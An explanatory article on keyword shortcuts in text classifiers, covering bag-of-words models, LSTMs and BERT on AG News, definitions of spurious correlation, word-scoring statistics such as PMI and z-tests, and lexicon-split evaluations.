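# Keyword Shortcuts in Text Classifiers

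## News topics, keywords and shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one or more categories from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and researchers have built others that sort news by subject or film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film. Many classifiers respond strongly to keywords, which are words that occur much more often in one category than in the others, such as "league" in sports news. A classifier has learned a keyword shortcut if it chooses the keyword's category even when the rest of the text points to another.

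Developers now usually train classifiers instead of writing their rules by hand. They collect a training set of documents and give each one a label, its correct category. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numbers, until the correct labels get high probabilities. Developers measure accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, on a test set of documents not used in training. Both sets are usually random samples of the same collection, which causes much of the trouble with keywords.

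AG News is one such collection, and a useful example because its categories are familiar. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from 496,835 articles by more than 2,000 news sources. They kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and used only each article's title and short description. From each category they drew 30,000 items for training and 1,900 for testing, 127,600 in all. The original categories differed in size. An early version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists 81,456 World articles but only 41,194 in Sci/Tech. Because the sampled categories are equal in size, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 25%.

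The items are short. *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) reproduces one Sports title, "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time". The word "gold" could equally appear in a report on metal prices. A reader files the item under Sports because they know Phelps is a swimmer, or because "giddy" and "for first time" suggest an athlete winning a medal.

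### Classifiers with and without word order

Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) group classifiers by the form of their text input in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a review that now covers methods up to May 2026. For keywords, the main difference is whether a classifier uses word order. Bag-of-words models ignore word positions, while recurrent networks and transformers use them (*Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, 2021).

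A bag-of-words model works from a list of a document's words and how often each occurs. "The league sold shares to investors" and "Investors sold shares to the league" produce the same list, so the model cannot tell them apart. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, a fast and popular program of this kind. The program stores a vector (a row of numbers) for each word, averages the vectors of the document's words, and multiplies the average by a matrix to get one score per category.

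Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that this can be simplified further, because multiplying an average by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each word's vector first and then averaging. One can therefore do the multiplication in advance and store one number per category for each word. On AG News, that means four numbers for "league" and four for "shares". The model averages these numbers over the words in a document and picks the category with the highest average. In two documents of equal length, "league" adds the same amount to the Sports score, whatever words surround it.

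Developers can recover a little word order by adding short runs of words, called n-grams, to the vocabulary. A phrase like "sold shares" then gets its own numbers. The model still cannot combine clues that are further apart.

Recurrent networks process words in order and update an internal state at each one. The usual type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2018) describes a common design in which one LSTM runs from left to right and a second from right to left. The network joins the two states at each word, so its representation of "league" can depend on "sold shares" further along. It then keeps the largest value that each number in the joined state reaches anywhere in the document, and a final layer turns these maxima into category probabilities. Taking the maximum makes it easy for the network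 to rely on keywords, because one word with a very strong response can fix part of the result for the whole text.

Transformers, the third kind, use attention to let each word position draw information from the other positions, and repeat this over several layers. BERT is the best-known transformer for classification. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text. To build a news classifier, a developer adds a new output layer and continues the training on labelled news, a step called fine-tuning. The first training gives BERT a good deal of information about words that may never appear in the labelled AG News items. DistilBERT is a version of BERT with 40% fewer weights. Large generative language models, also transformers, can classify without fine-tuning if the user describes the categories in a prompt.

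Recurrent networks and transformers can represent what a word means in its sentence, but they may not use this ability, because training rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them. Sachan and colleagues asked whether these networks compose the meaning of a sentence or still rely on a few keywords, and suspected the latter.

### A league that sells shares

The formula for naive Bayes, one of the oldest bag-of-words classifiers, shows how a keyword can mislead a classifier. It starts with the prior odds of one category against another. For each word in the document, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the word's frequency in the first category to its frequency in the second.

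The following figures are invented. "League" occurs in 3% of Sports items and 0.1% of Business items, a ratio of 30 in favour of Sports. "Shares" occurs in 4% of Business items and 0.2% of Sports items, a ratio of 20 in favour of Business. Both categories are equally common, so the starting odds are 1. For the sentence "The league sold shares to investors", and using these two words alone, the odds of Sports against Business are

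(3 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 4) = 30 / 20 = 1.5,

which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, for Sports. Most readers would choose Business. The league is merely the seller here, and the event is a sale of shares.

Both frequencies are correct, but the model multiplies them as if they were independent evidence and takes no account of what the league is doing. Counting more words may correct the error. If "investors" were also 20 times as frequent in Business, the odds for Sports would fall to 0.075, a probability of about 7%. But more words can also make the error worse. If the sentence also included "this season", and "season" occurred in exactly the same items as "league", it would add no information, yet naive Bayes would multiply by 30 a second time. Based on "league", "season" and "shares", the odds for Sports would rise to 45, a probability of 98%.

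That second error comes from the assumption that gives the method its name, that words occur independently of each other within a category. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, notes that using both single words and overlapping word pairs as features violates this assumption by construction. A word that never occurs in the Business training items creates another problem, because its ratio would be infinite and would decide the classification of every document containing it. Developers therefore add a small constant to all counts.

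### Evidence, excess weight and accident

Relying on a keyword can be reasonable. If all one knows about an item is that it contains "league", Sports is the right guess, at 30 to 1 on the invented figures. The word is legitimate evidence in a match report, and a classifier that ignored it would be worse. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) regard heavy reliance on keywords as a form of shortcut, but they grant that shortcuts are not always harmful and can help accuracy on text that resembles the training data.

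The problem starts when a classifier gives a keyword too much weight relative to the other words. Moon and colleagues illustrate this with a category about the company Apple. If most of the training documents contain the word "Apple", a classifier can do well by checking for that word alone. It will then go wrong on "I ate an apple this morning", which contains the keyword but has nothing to do with the company. A reliable classifier should recognise that this sentence belongs to none of its categories. In their example of the reverse case, a sentence about the company begins "Tim Cook said that" and doesn't contain the keyword, and Tim Cook's name doesn't appear in the training documents either.

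The two sentences test different things. To classify the one about the apple at breakfast, the classifier must give less weight to a word from its training data. To classify the one about Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, it needs another clue. A bag-of-words model trained only on the labelled documents has no weight for a name that doesn't appear in them, so it will fail unless other words in the sentence help. A fine-tuned BERT could succeed because its earlier training may have included his name. Moon and colleagues took both failures as reasons for a training method that pushes the classifier to rely more on the surrounding words.

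Other words have no bearing on the category but happen to accompany it in the data. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation, though they disagree about the exact definition. Verma examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles come from one news agency, Reuters. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The name is not reliable evidence that a story is true, because anybody can type it into a false story and true stories from other publishers lack it.

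A simple word-based classifier scored almost as well without the agency's name, though that name alone would nearly have been enough to classify the articles. When Verma removed the name, along with subject fields that gave the answer away and duplicate articles, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the highest weights, the classifier still reached 0.926, because the two groups of publishers write differently in so many small ways that it could use other words. A word that appears much more often in one group is therefore an available shortcut, but the difference in counts doesn't show that a classifier depends on it.

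### Equal scores from different methods

On AG News, accuracy mostly does not distinguish a classifier that understands the text from one that spots keywords. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues, Joulin and colleagues, and Sada, Mishin and colleagues (*LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, 2026). The first two groups used the full training set, while the third used 10,000 training items and 2,000 test items.

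| Classifier | Word order | Accuracy on AG News | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | no | 88.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| N-grams of up to five words, weighted by rarity | within phrases | 92.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LSTM | yes | 86.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| fastText, single words | no | 91.5% | Joulin and colleagues |
| fastText, with word pairs | within pairs | 92.5% | Joulin and colleagues |
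| Naive Bayes, with word pairs | within pairs | 89.1% | Sada and colleagues |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | yes | 90.6% | Sada and colleagues |
| Language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | yes | 93.3% | Sada and colleagues |
| Language model with 27 billion weights, prompted | yes | 89.0% | Sada and colleagues |

The fine-tuned language model beats naive Bayes by about four points. The prompted model does not, and Sada and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and naive Bayes. They tested the prompted models on only 500 items, where chance alone shifts a score near 89% by about 1.4 points in either direction. Four larger models, the biggest with a trillion weights, scored between 83.2% and 88.2%. Sada and colleagues attribute one of these results to the model's tendency to generate too much text on a simple task. Test accuracy also depends on familiarity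 with a collection's labeling habits, as well as comprehension, so naive Bayes may have benefited from seeing 10,000 examples of how AG News assigns topics, such as whether a software firm's profit report belongs in Business or Sci/Tech, while the prompted models saw none.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. Sada and colleagues let naive Bayes handle the items on which it was confident and passed the other 24% to the 27-billion-weight language model. The combination scored 89.6%, against 85.6% for naive Bayes alone and 88.8% for the language model alone. It could beat the language model only if naive Bayes was right on some items where the language model was wrong. The gain was only 0.8 points, so this is weak evidence at best.

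The gap between single-word classifiers and larger networks depends on the task. Scherp and colleagues report that on R8, a set of Reuters news stories in eight topics, a linear classifier using single words scored 97.5% and BERT scored 98.0%. On classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the scores were 76.4% and 86.6%. Combining words is more useful for judging sentiment than topic, since "good" and "not good" share their most telling word. Some of BERT's ten-point lead on the reviews probably comes from its pretraining, though, because the review set has only 7,108 training sentences and many useful words must be rare in it. BERT can probably go beyond single words when the task requires it, but these scores don't show whether it does so on news topics, where single words are nearly enough.

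Because test items are sampled randomly, words are linked to labels in the same way as in the training set, so "league" indicates Sports in both. Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only on items where they give different answers, and items where a keyword misleads, such as a story about a league selling shares, are uncommon. On the full AG News test set of 7,600 items, one percentage point of accuracy is 76 items.

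A classifier with a nearly perfect score can also do worse on new topics. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT on the collection of real and fake news, and it reached an F1 of 0.9993 on test articles from the same mix of topics. He then trained it on some topics and tested it on others. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell 12.9 points, while the simple word-based classifier's fell 5.2. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on held-back articles from its training topics.

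## What word counts in the training data show

The easiest way to look for keyword shortcuts is to count words in the labelled documents, which researchers can do before training a classifier. The counts yield a list of words that a classifier could use as shortcuts, though which words rank highest depends heavily on the formula used to score them.

### Scoring words by category

Raw counts are of little use, because the most frequent words in Sports items are words like "the" and "to", which are about as frequent everywhere else. Tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by giving less weight to words that occur in many documents. In its usual form, the score of a word in a document is

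tf-idf = (number of times the word occurs in the document) × ln(N / d),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in 400 of the 120,000 training items of AG News has a second factor of ln 300, or 5.7, while a word that appears in 100,000 has ln 1.2, or 0.18. One occurrence of the rarer word therefore counts about 30 times as much. The units needn't be words. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* is one case: this 2025 comparison used short sequences of letters, since German has many long compounds that a list of whole words represents badly.

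Tf-idf does not use the category labels, so a rare name gets a high score whether it appears only in Sports or equally in all four categories. Finding a category's keywords requires averaging the scores over its documents and comparing the averages across categories.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) uses the labels directly. For a word w and a category y it is

PMI = log₂ [p(y | w) / p(y)],

where p(y | w) is the share of the items containing w that belong to y, and p(y) is the share of all items that belong to y. Suppose a word appears in 400 AG News items and 320 of them are Sports. Its share is 80% against an expected 25%, a ratio of 3.2, so the PMI is 1.68. Now take a misspelled name that appears once, in a Sports item. Its share is 100%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2, the highest value possible here. PMI thus ranks a typing error above a good keyword.

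Researchers used to get round this by ignoring words below some minimum count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, called such cutoffs arbitrary and proposed a standard significance test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in the category, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the category. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as n grows. For the word that appears in 400 items, counted once per item, z is (0.80 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 25. For the misspelled name, z is only 1.7, so the test sensibly ranks it below the other word.

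The z statistic also has a weakness with very common words. A word that appears in 40,000 items, 26% of them Sports, gets a z of about 4.6. Chance alone would produce a value that high about twice in a million tries. But knowing that an item contains the word raises the probability of Sports only from 25% to 26%, which is close to useless. A high z means that a link almost certainly exists, but the link may be tiny, so judging its strength also requires p̂ or the PMI.

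Testing a whole vocabulary also requires a stricter threshold, because among thousands of words some will look significant by luck. Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 1% by the 28,000 words in their data, giving a threshold of roughly z = 5. The word at 26% would just miss this threshold if it appeared in 40,000 items and would pass if it appeared in 50,000. On AG News, at the same threshold, a word in 100 items would need 47% of them in one category, while a word in 10,000 items would need 27%.

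The 28,000 words came from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Its three labels record whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Gardner and colleagues found far more words with a significant link to a label than one would expect from a search by PMI. PMI is good at finding words like "nobody", which appears almost exclusively in contradictions. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z values for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words are only slightly more common under one label, and few people would think of them as keywords.

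### "Amazing" and biased sampling

After finding many links between single words and labels, Gardner and colleagues went further and argued that every such correlation in a language understanding task is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature on its own makes any label more likely than another, so all the information about the label is in how the features combine.

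Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. They grant that most reviews containing it are positive, and that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use that pattern. But the word can also appear in a sarcastic review, or after "far from". A person who knows English reads the rest of the sentence before deciding. On this view, a classifier that relies on the word alone has learned something about how people tend to write reviews, but nothing about how words combine to produce meaning.

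Where do the correlations come from, if the task itself has none? Gardner and colleagues describe a simple sampling process. Start from an unbiased supply of sentences in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative ones. Somebody collects sentences from it, but whenever they come across "amazing" in a negative sentence, they throw it away with probability r and draw another. For every positive sentence with the word that they keep, they keep on average 1 − r negative ones. The positive share is therefore

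1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this is one half, with r = 0.5 it is two thirds, and with r = 1 every sentence containing "amazing" is positive. Gardner and colleagues offer the process as a rough model of the outcome of many biases, such as instructions that prompt paid annotators to use certain phrases, or the habits of the people who wrote the reviews. They don't believe that people literally build datasets this way.

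Collecting more data by the same process does not remove the bias. If r is 0.1, the positive share settles at 52.6%. With 1,000 sentences containing the word, z is about 1.7, which nobody would notice, but with 100,000 it is about 16.6. Under Gardner and colleagues' formula, the expected deviation stays the same as the dataset grows and only becomes easier to detect, although they conclude that larger datasets deviate increasingly from a competency problem. Consistent with the formula, far fewer words crossed the threshold when they repeated the test on about a quarter of SNLI.

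Using more annotators helps if their biases differ, because the differences average out, but shared biases remain. Another remedy is to edit existing texts and label them again. Gardner and colleagues compared two collections edited in this way. In a set of yes/no questions, 43% of the edits involving the median word reversed the label, and after editing, almost all words' links to labels were within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many word–label links as the originals. For example, replacing "amazing" with "awful" and changing the label to negative leaves each word with its usual label. According to the mathematical result behind the comparison, edits should reverse the label about half the time, but this assumes that words, edits and reversals are all independent, and Gardner and colleagues admit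 that human editing of real text can't meet that assumption.

### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this puts very different words in the same class. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both more common in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" usually does not. Some reviewers may also dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" means something bad.

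He separates two properties. A word is uninformative if knowing that it occurs doesn't change the probability of any label, which is the condition that Gardner and colleagues set. The label is invariant to a word if replacing that word would never change the correct label. A table of counts is enough to show whether a word is uninformative, but establishing invariance also requires some knowledge of the task, because it depends on what the label would be if the text were different.

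A small artificial language shows that neither property implies the other. Every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The subject determines what the review is about, and the other two parts determine whether it is positive. Suppose 40% of the reviews are positive about pizza, 40% are negative about sushi, 10% are negative about pizza, and 10% are positive about sushi. "Pizza" is then highly informative, since 80% of the reviews that mention it are positive, but changing the subject would never change the sentiment. This is a spurious correlation in the classical sense, and it will mislead a classifier when it is used in a town where the sushi is better.

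Conversely, a word can affect the label even when it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Suppose half of the positive reviews contain "was great" and the other half "wasn't awful", while half of the negative reviews contain "was awful" and the other half "wasn't great". "Great", "awful", "was" and "wasn't" are each equally common in both groups, so none of them predicts the label on its own. Replacing "great" with "awful" still reverses the label every time.

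For all words to be uninformative, people would have to write "wasn't awful" exactly as often as "was great". They don't, and Eisenstein argues that no reasonable person would call this a bias in the data. He thinks Gardner and colleagues blamed the annotators too much. Each rule added to the artificial language requires another exact balance, so in any realistic language practically all words will be informative. If all of them count as spurious, the term no longer distinguishes the words that cause trouble. Eisenstein would focus on words that are informative even though changing them doesn't change the label, such as actors' names in film reviews.

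He points out that his proposal also has a gap, because it treats "wasn't" and "great" alike, since replacing either can reverse the label. Much of the interest in spurious correlations began when researchers noticed that negation words strongly predict the contradiction label in datasets like SNLI. Many people feel that a classifier shouldn't learn that link, but neither definition explains why "wasn't" should be treated differently from "great".

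### "League" under both definitions

Neither side worked through topic classification, where the disagreement is sharper. By the standard of Gardner and colleagues, "league" has a spurious correlation with Sports unless it is equally common in all four categories. That would make it as spurious as the name "Reuters" in Verma's collection of real and fake news, which is hard to accept, because news about leagues is mostly sports news even without annotator bias. Gardner and colleagues could reply that their claim is about understanding language, and that sorting news by topic doesn't require much of it.

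Eisenstein's distinction fits "Reuters" and "league" better. Whether a story is true doesn't depend on the word "Reuters", so the word's correlation with the label is spurious. Replacing "league" can change the correct label, since "League names new chairman" belongs in Sports and "Bank names new chairman" belongs in Business, so its correlation with Sports is genuine.

In "The league sold shares to investors", though, replacing "league" with "bank" leaves the item in Business. The same word can decide the topic of one headline and be irrelevant to the topic of another. A classifier that files the shares headline under Sports has given too much weight to good evidence, which is different from learning a spurious correlation. Both definitions sort words into good and bad, but a keyword shortcut is a fault in how a classifier uses a word.

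The stricter standard, that every word be equally common in all four categories, is still useful for building tests. On such a test, a single-word classifier could do no better than guessing, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from combinations of words. The test would need as many stories about the finances, politics and technology of sports leagues as about their matches. That mix would be very different from a newspaper's, but the test would show whether a classifier uses more than keywords.

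Some researchers sort keywords by meaning instead. Guo, Han and Huang (2021), in *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, first select words that are much more frequent in one category, using a formula similar to PMI that also favours common words. They then compare each selected word with the category's name, using word vectors from a separate program that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They treat words close to the name as real indicators and the rest as fake ones. In a business story, this method classed "bank", "market" and "investors" as real, and "Italian" and "December" as fake.

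Fake indicators can strongly affect a classifier's predictions. Guo and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on four categories of a Chinese document collection, and it scored 98.92% on the test set. Inserting the word "team" into a sentence about education changed the prediction to sport. The classifier also labelled a stock phrase from academic abstracts as sport, because many of the sport documents were research papers. "Team" is an odd word to call fake, however, since it is closely related to sport and misleads the classifier only because it is related to other topics too. Similarity of meaning can separate "league" from "December", but like the two definitions, it gives a word the same status in every sentence.

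### Comparing sentences that differ in a word

Answering Eisenstein's question of whether the label would change if the word did requires pairs of texts that differ only in that word. Creating them by editing thousands of sentences by hand is slow. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, instead looked for approximate pairs already in the data.

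They began with logistic regression, a classifier that adds up one learned weight per word and converts the sum into a probability, and took the words with the largest weights. On film reviews, the list included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "spielberg", since many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews. The surname of the action-film actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than "failure".

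For each sentence containing such a word, they removed the word and kept up to five words on either side. They used BERT to turn this context into a vector, then searched the other sentences for the most similar context around a different word. Positive sentences are labelled 1 and negative ones −1. The word's estimated effect is the average difference in label between the sentences containing it and their matches.

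The method matched "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. The difference between their labels is 2, which suggests that "refreshing" makes a sentence positive. "Under the direction of spielberg" was matched with "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive. The difference is 0, so the director's name doesn't seem to affect the label. A single pair is weak evidence. "Rare" is hardly a negative word, and the sentence containing it is probably negative because of the words that follow the compared part. The method relies on such accidents averaging out over many pairs, and an uncommon word may have few good matches.

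Wang and Culotta therefore recorded both the average difference and how similar the matches were, and trained a second classifier to predict from these figures whether a word is spurious. Two people labelled its training words as spurious or genuine, agreeing on 96% of them. Wang and Culotta measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen spurious word above a randomly chosen genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

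| Collection | Labelled words | AUC, trained on the same collection | AUC, trained on a related collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, on words chosen to be hard because they all correlate strongly with a label. According to the paper's text, scores on the tweets fell when the training words came from the related collection, but its figures show that they rose and that scores on the toxic comments fell by almost 10 points.

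As a practical test, Wang and Culotta deleted words from the document classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They scored it separately on sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence that mentions Spielberg. This is close to what other researchers call worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst. On these sentences, the classifier's AUC improved by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for Kindle reviews. On sentences where the spurious words point to the right label, it fell by about 20% in both collections. Sentences of the second kind are more common, so the overall score fell, and anyone judging the classifier by a random test sample would reject the change.

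The method would probably struggle with "league". A news item about a league usually has several other sports words close by, so the most similar context would tend to come from another Sports item. The labels would then agree, the difference would be 0, and "league" would look much like "spielberg". A matched pair is more informative for sentiment, which often depends on one adjective, than for topic, which is usually spread over the whole item.

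### How far single words go

If topic is spread over so many words, a classifier that just adds up the evidence from each word should do well. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) compared a single-word naive Bayes classifier with a small transformer on four tasks. On AG News, naive Bayes scored 89.6% and the transformer 91.7%. The scores were 77.8% and 77.2% on film reviews, and 92.6% and 92.3% on telling objective from subjective sentences, so the transformer gained nothing from word order on these two tasks. It did better on TREC, a set of short questions sorted by the kind of answer they require, scoring 88.6% against 74.8%. "How many people" calls for a number, and a classifier that treats "how" and "many" separately has less information for recognizing that.

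This transformer started with ready-made word vectors but was otherwise trained only on the labelled texts. Larger, pretrained models do better. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve classifiers on 22 collections. One of the simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which takes tf-idf scores as input and, like logistic regression, gives each feature one weight per category. The figures below are macro-F1, the F1 averaged over the categories. The last column gives the best of five fine-tuned language models with seven or eight billion weights.

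| Collection | Task | Linear SVM | BERT | Best large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | news topic | 91.8 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | discussion topic | 89.8 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| WOS-5736 | research field | 91.2 | 89.7 | 91.9 |
| TREC | type of question | 68.8 | 87.6 | 96.1 |
| SST2 | film sentiment | 78.9 | 91.5 | 96.5 |

On the first three datasets, the linear model is within four points of the best large model, and on two of them it beats BERT. On the last two, it is 17 to 27 points behind. The gap on AG News is small, but going from 91.8 to 95.7 removes close to half of the linear model's errors, so the large models must be using information that it misses. The scores don't show whether that information is word order or something from their pretraining.

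The gap also depends on the choice of baseline. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) lists 89.64% for a tf-idf model on AG News and 94.75% for BERT, a five-point gap, while Cunha and colleagues found a two-point gap. The 2026 paper's figures come from different earlier papers, whereas Cunha and colleagues tuned their SVM and ran both classifiers on the same data splits.

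Sometimes the network does worse than word counts for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, compared BERT with a linear SVM that used only single words, on six collections of legal documents. On US Supreme Court opinions the SVM reached an F1 of 78.1, against 68.3 for BERT in an earlier study. On three other collections the two scored within about a point of each other. BERT was clearly ahead on two sets of human rights cases, with 71.2 against 64.0 on the first, but only because the earlier researchers had cut each long case into segments and combined the results. By default BERT reads only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a document. When Lin and colleagues ran it that way, its score on the first set fell to 61.9, below the SVM's. They recommend always running a simple baseline, mainly because it can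 expose errors like this one.

Good results from single words don't carry over to text from other sources, and in at least one case a neural network's results didn't either. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier built on HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT. On validation data from the same source as the training data, the classifier scored 0.911, averaged over the categories, and logistic regression on short runs of words and letters scored 0.868. On text from another source, they scored 0.496 and 0.462. Both scores fell by about 0.41, and the network kept most of its small lead. This would be expected if the network relied on much the same vocabulary as the linear model, but also if the two collections were labeled differently.

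Two classifiers can have near-equal scores without working in the same way. In the comparison by Friedman and colleagues, naive Bayes was wrong on 10.4% of AG News and the transformer on 8.3%. If the transformer's errors are all among those of naive Bayes, and it makes the same wrong choice each time, their answers differ on only 2.1% of the items. If they have no errors in common, their answers differ on 18.7%. The published accuracies are compatible with both. Even identical answers wouldn't show that the two work in the same way, since a match report contains words like "league", "season" and "striker" as well as sentences about somebody winning. One classifier could rely on the words and the other on the sentences, and they would still agree on ordinary news.

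### Words a classifier could use and words it does use

In naive Bayes, the word counts determine the decision rule. Other classifiers fit their weights jointly, so a word's count alone doesn't determine its weight.

If "league" and "season" occur in exactly the same training items, they have the same PMI and z. Logistic regression could give "league" a weight of 3 and "season" a weight of 0, the reverse, or 1.5 to each. All three versions produce the same probability for every training item. But for a new item that contains "league" without "season", the first version adds 3 to the Sports score, the second adds nothing and the third adds 1.5. One can look up the weights of a logistic regression, but a transformer has no single weight for "league".

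Gardner and colleagues also tested whether these word counts were reflected in a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single words as input. They put each word in place of the first sentence and left the second empty, then did the reverse. Among words that occur at least 20 times, they compared the 50 with the highest z values for each label with the 50 with the lowest. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

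Gardner and colleagues did the same with RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, on RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data. This model responded very little to the words that the test had ranked highest, and the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They attributed this to the smaller dataset, though the model was different as well.

Even the larger effects on SNLI come from inputs that nobody would write. Gardner and colleagues chose them because swapping high-z for low-z words in real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense, and they warn that the models may respond differently to the same words in context. For example, the preference ALBERT shows when "there" is the only word in the input might disappear in a full sentence.

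## Tests on documents that lack the training keywords

Real documents make a more natural test than single words. If a classifier depends on the keywords in its training set, its accuracy should fall on documents that belong to the same categories but don't contain those keywords. Sachan and colleagues built such a test in 2018, with cases like scientific papers in mind. A paper about a newly discovered optical phenomenon still belongs under optics, even though no training document contains the phenomenon's name.

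Sachan and colleagues used a lexicon split, which divides a collection into training and test documents so that keywords from the training documents don't occur in the test documents. Deleting the keywords from the test documents instead would have damaged the text.

### Dividing a collection by its keywords

The researchers first chose the keywords by scoring every run of one to five words with tf-idf and training a naive Bayes classifier on the entire collection, including the future test documents. They then divided each term's weight in each category by its lowest weight in any category, which gave high scores to terms far more typical of one category than of another. The top-scoring terms became the keywords, up to 150 per category for scientific abstracts and 1,500 for film reviews.

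For each category, they then built a graph with a point for every keyword and every document, and a line from each document to each keyword in it. Points linked by lines, either directly or through other points, form a connected component. They used the documents in the largest component as the training set and the rest as the test set.

In an invented example with five sports items, the first contains the keywords "league" and "season", the second "season" and "striker", the third only "regatta", the fourth "regatta" and "yacht", and the fifth none of these. "Season" connects the first two items in a component of five points (two items and three keywords). "Regatta" connects the third and fourth items in a component of four points. The fifth item is a component by itself. The first two items go into the training set because they belong to the largest component. A classifier trained on them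 has to recognise a report on a regatta as sport even though the word "regatta" doesn't appear in those items.

If the test set was too small, Sachan and colleagues shortened the keyword list and started again, because a graph with fewer keywords breaks into more pieces. In the computer vision category of their scientific abstracts, the training keywords included "image segmentation" and "super resolution", and the test keywords included "optical flow" and "pose estimation".

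Many of the keywords are phrases, and the split separates whole phrases but not the individual words in them. For example, "humanoid robot" is a training keyword for robotics and "multi robot" is a test keyword, so "robot" appears in both sets. A classifier could rely on "robot" alone, and the test would not detect this.

### Accuracy on random and lexicon splits

Sachan and colleagues used three collections. The first consists of titles and abstracts of more than a million papers on the preprint server arXiv, in 127 subject categories. The second has about 2.5 million film reviews from the website IMDB, in five classes from most negative to most positive. The third, ACL IMDB, is an older set of about 50,000 reviews, each positive or negative. For comparison, they also divided each collection at random in roughly the same proportions. The table gives the accuracy on the random split first,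 then on the lexicon split.

| Classifier | arXiv abstracts | IMDB reviews, five classes | ACL IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 57.6 / 40.4 | 54.9 / 41.6 | 89.8 / 79.3 |
| Logistic regression | 65.2 / 40.6 | 60.0 / 41.9 | 90.5 / 80.6 |
| fastText | 66.8 / 43.8 | 57.9 / 45.1 | 88.5 / 80.5 |
| BiLSTM (two LSTMs in opposite directions) | 67.8 / 46.5 | 64.8 / 48.9 | 91.4 / 83.1 |

Every classifier did worse on the lexicon split. The BiLSTM lost 21.3 points on the abstracts and 8.3 on ACL IMDB. For the five-class reviews, the paper reports a loss of 18.9 points, but the accuracies it lists differ by 15.9. On the abstracts, the BiLSTM's accuracy of 46.5% over 127 categories was far above chance, so it used other clues in many of them.

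The BiLSTM's lead over logistic regression grew from 2.6 points on the random split of the abstracts to 5.9 on the lexicon split. The BiLSTM may have made some use of context, but its word vectors could also explain the larger lead. Sachan and colleagues gave their networks vectors already trained on the text of the training and test documents together. If "optical flow" appears in similar surroundings to "image segmentation", its words get similar vectors, and the network can treat the new phrase much like the old one.

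Results from another network, Deep Sets, suggest that the word vectors matter. Deep Sets takes these vectors as input but ignores word order. On the random split of the five-class reviews, it scored 52.0%, eight points below logistic regression. On the lexicon split, it scored 46.8%, about five points above logistic regression and only two below the BiLSTM.

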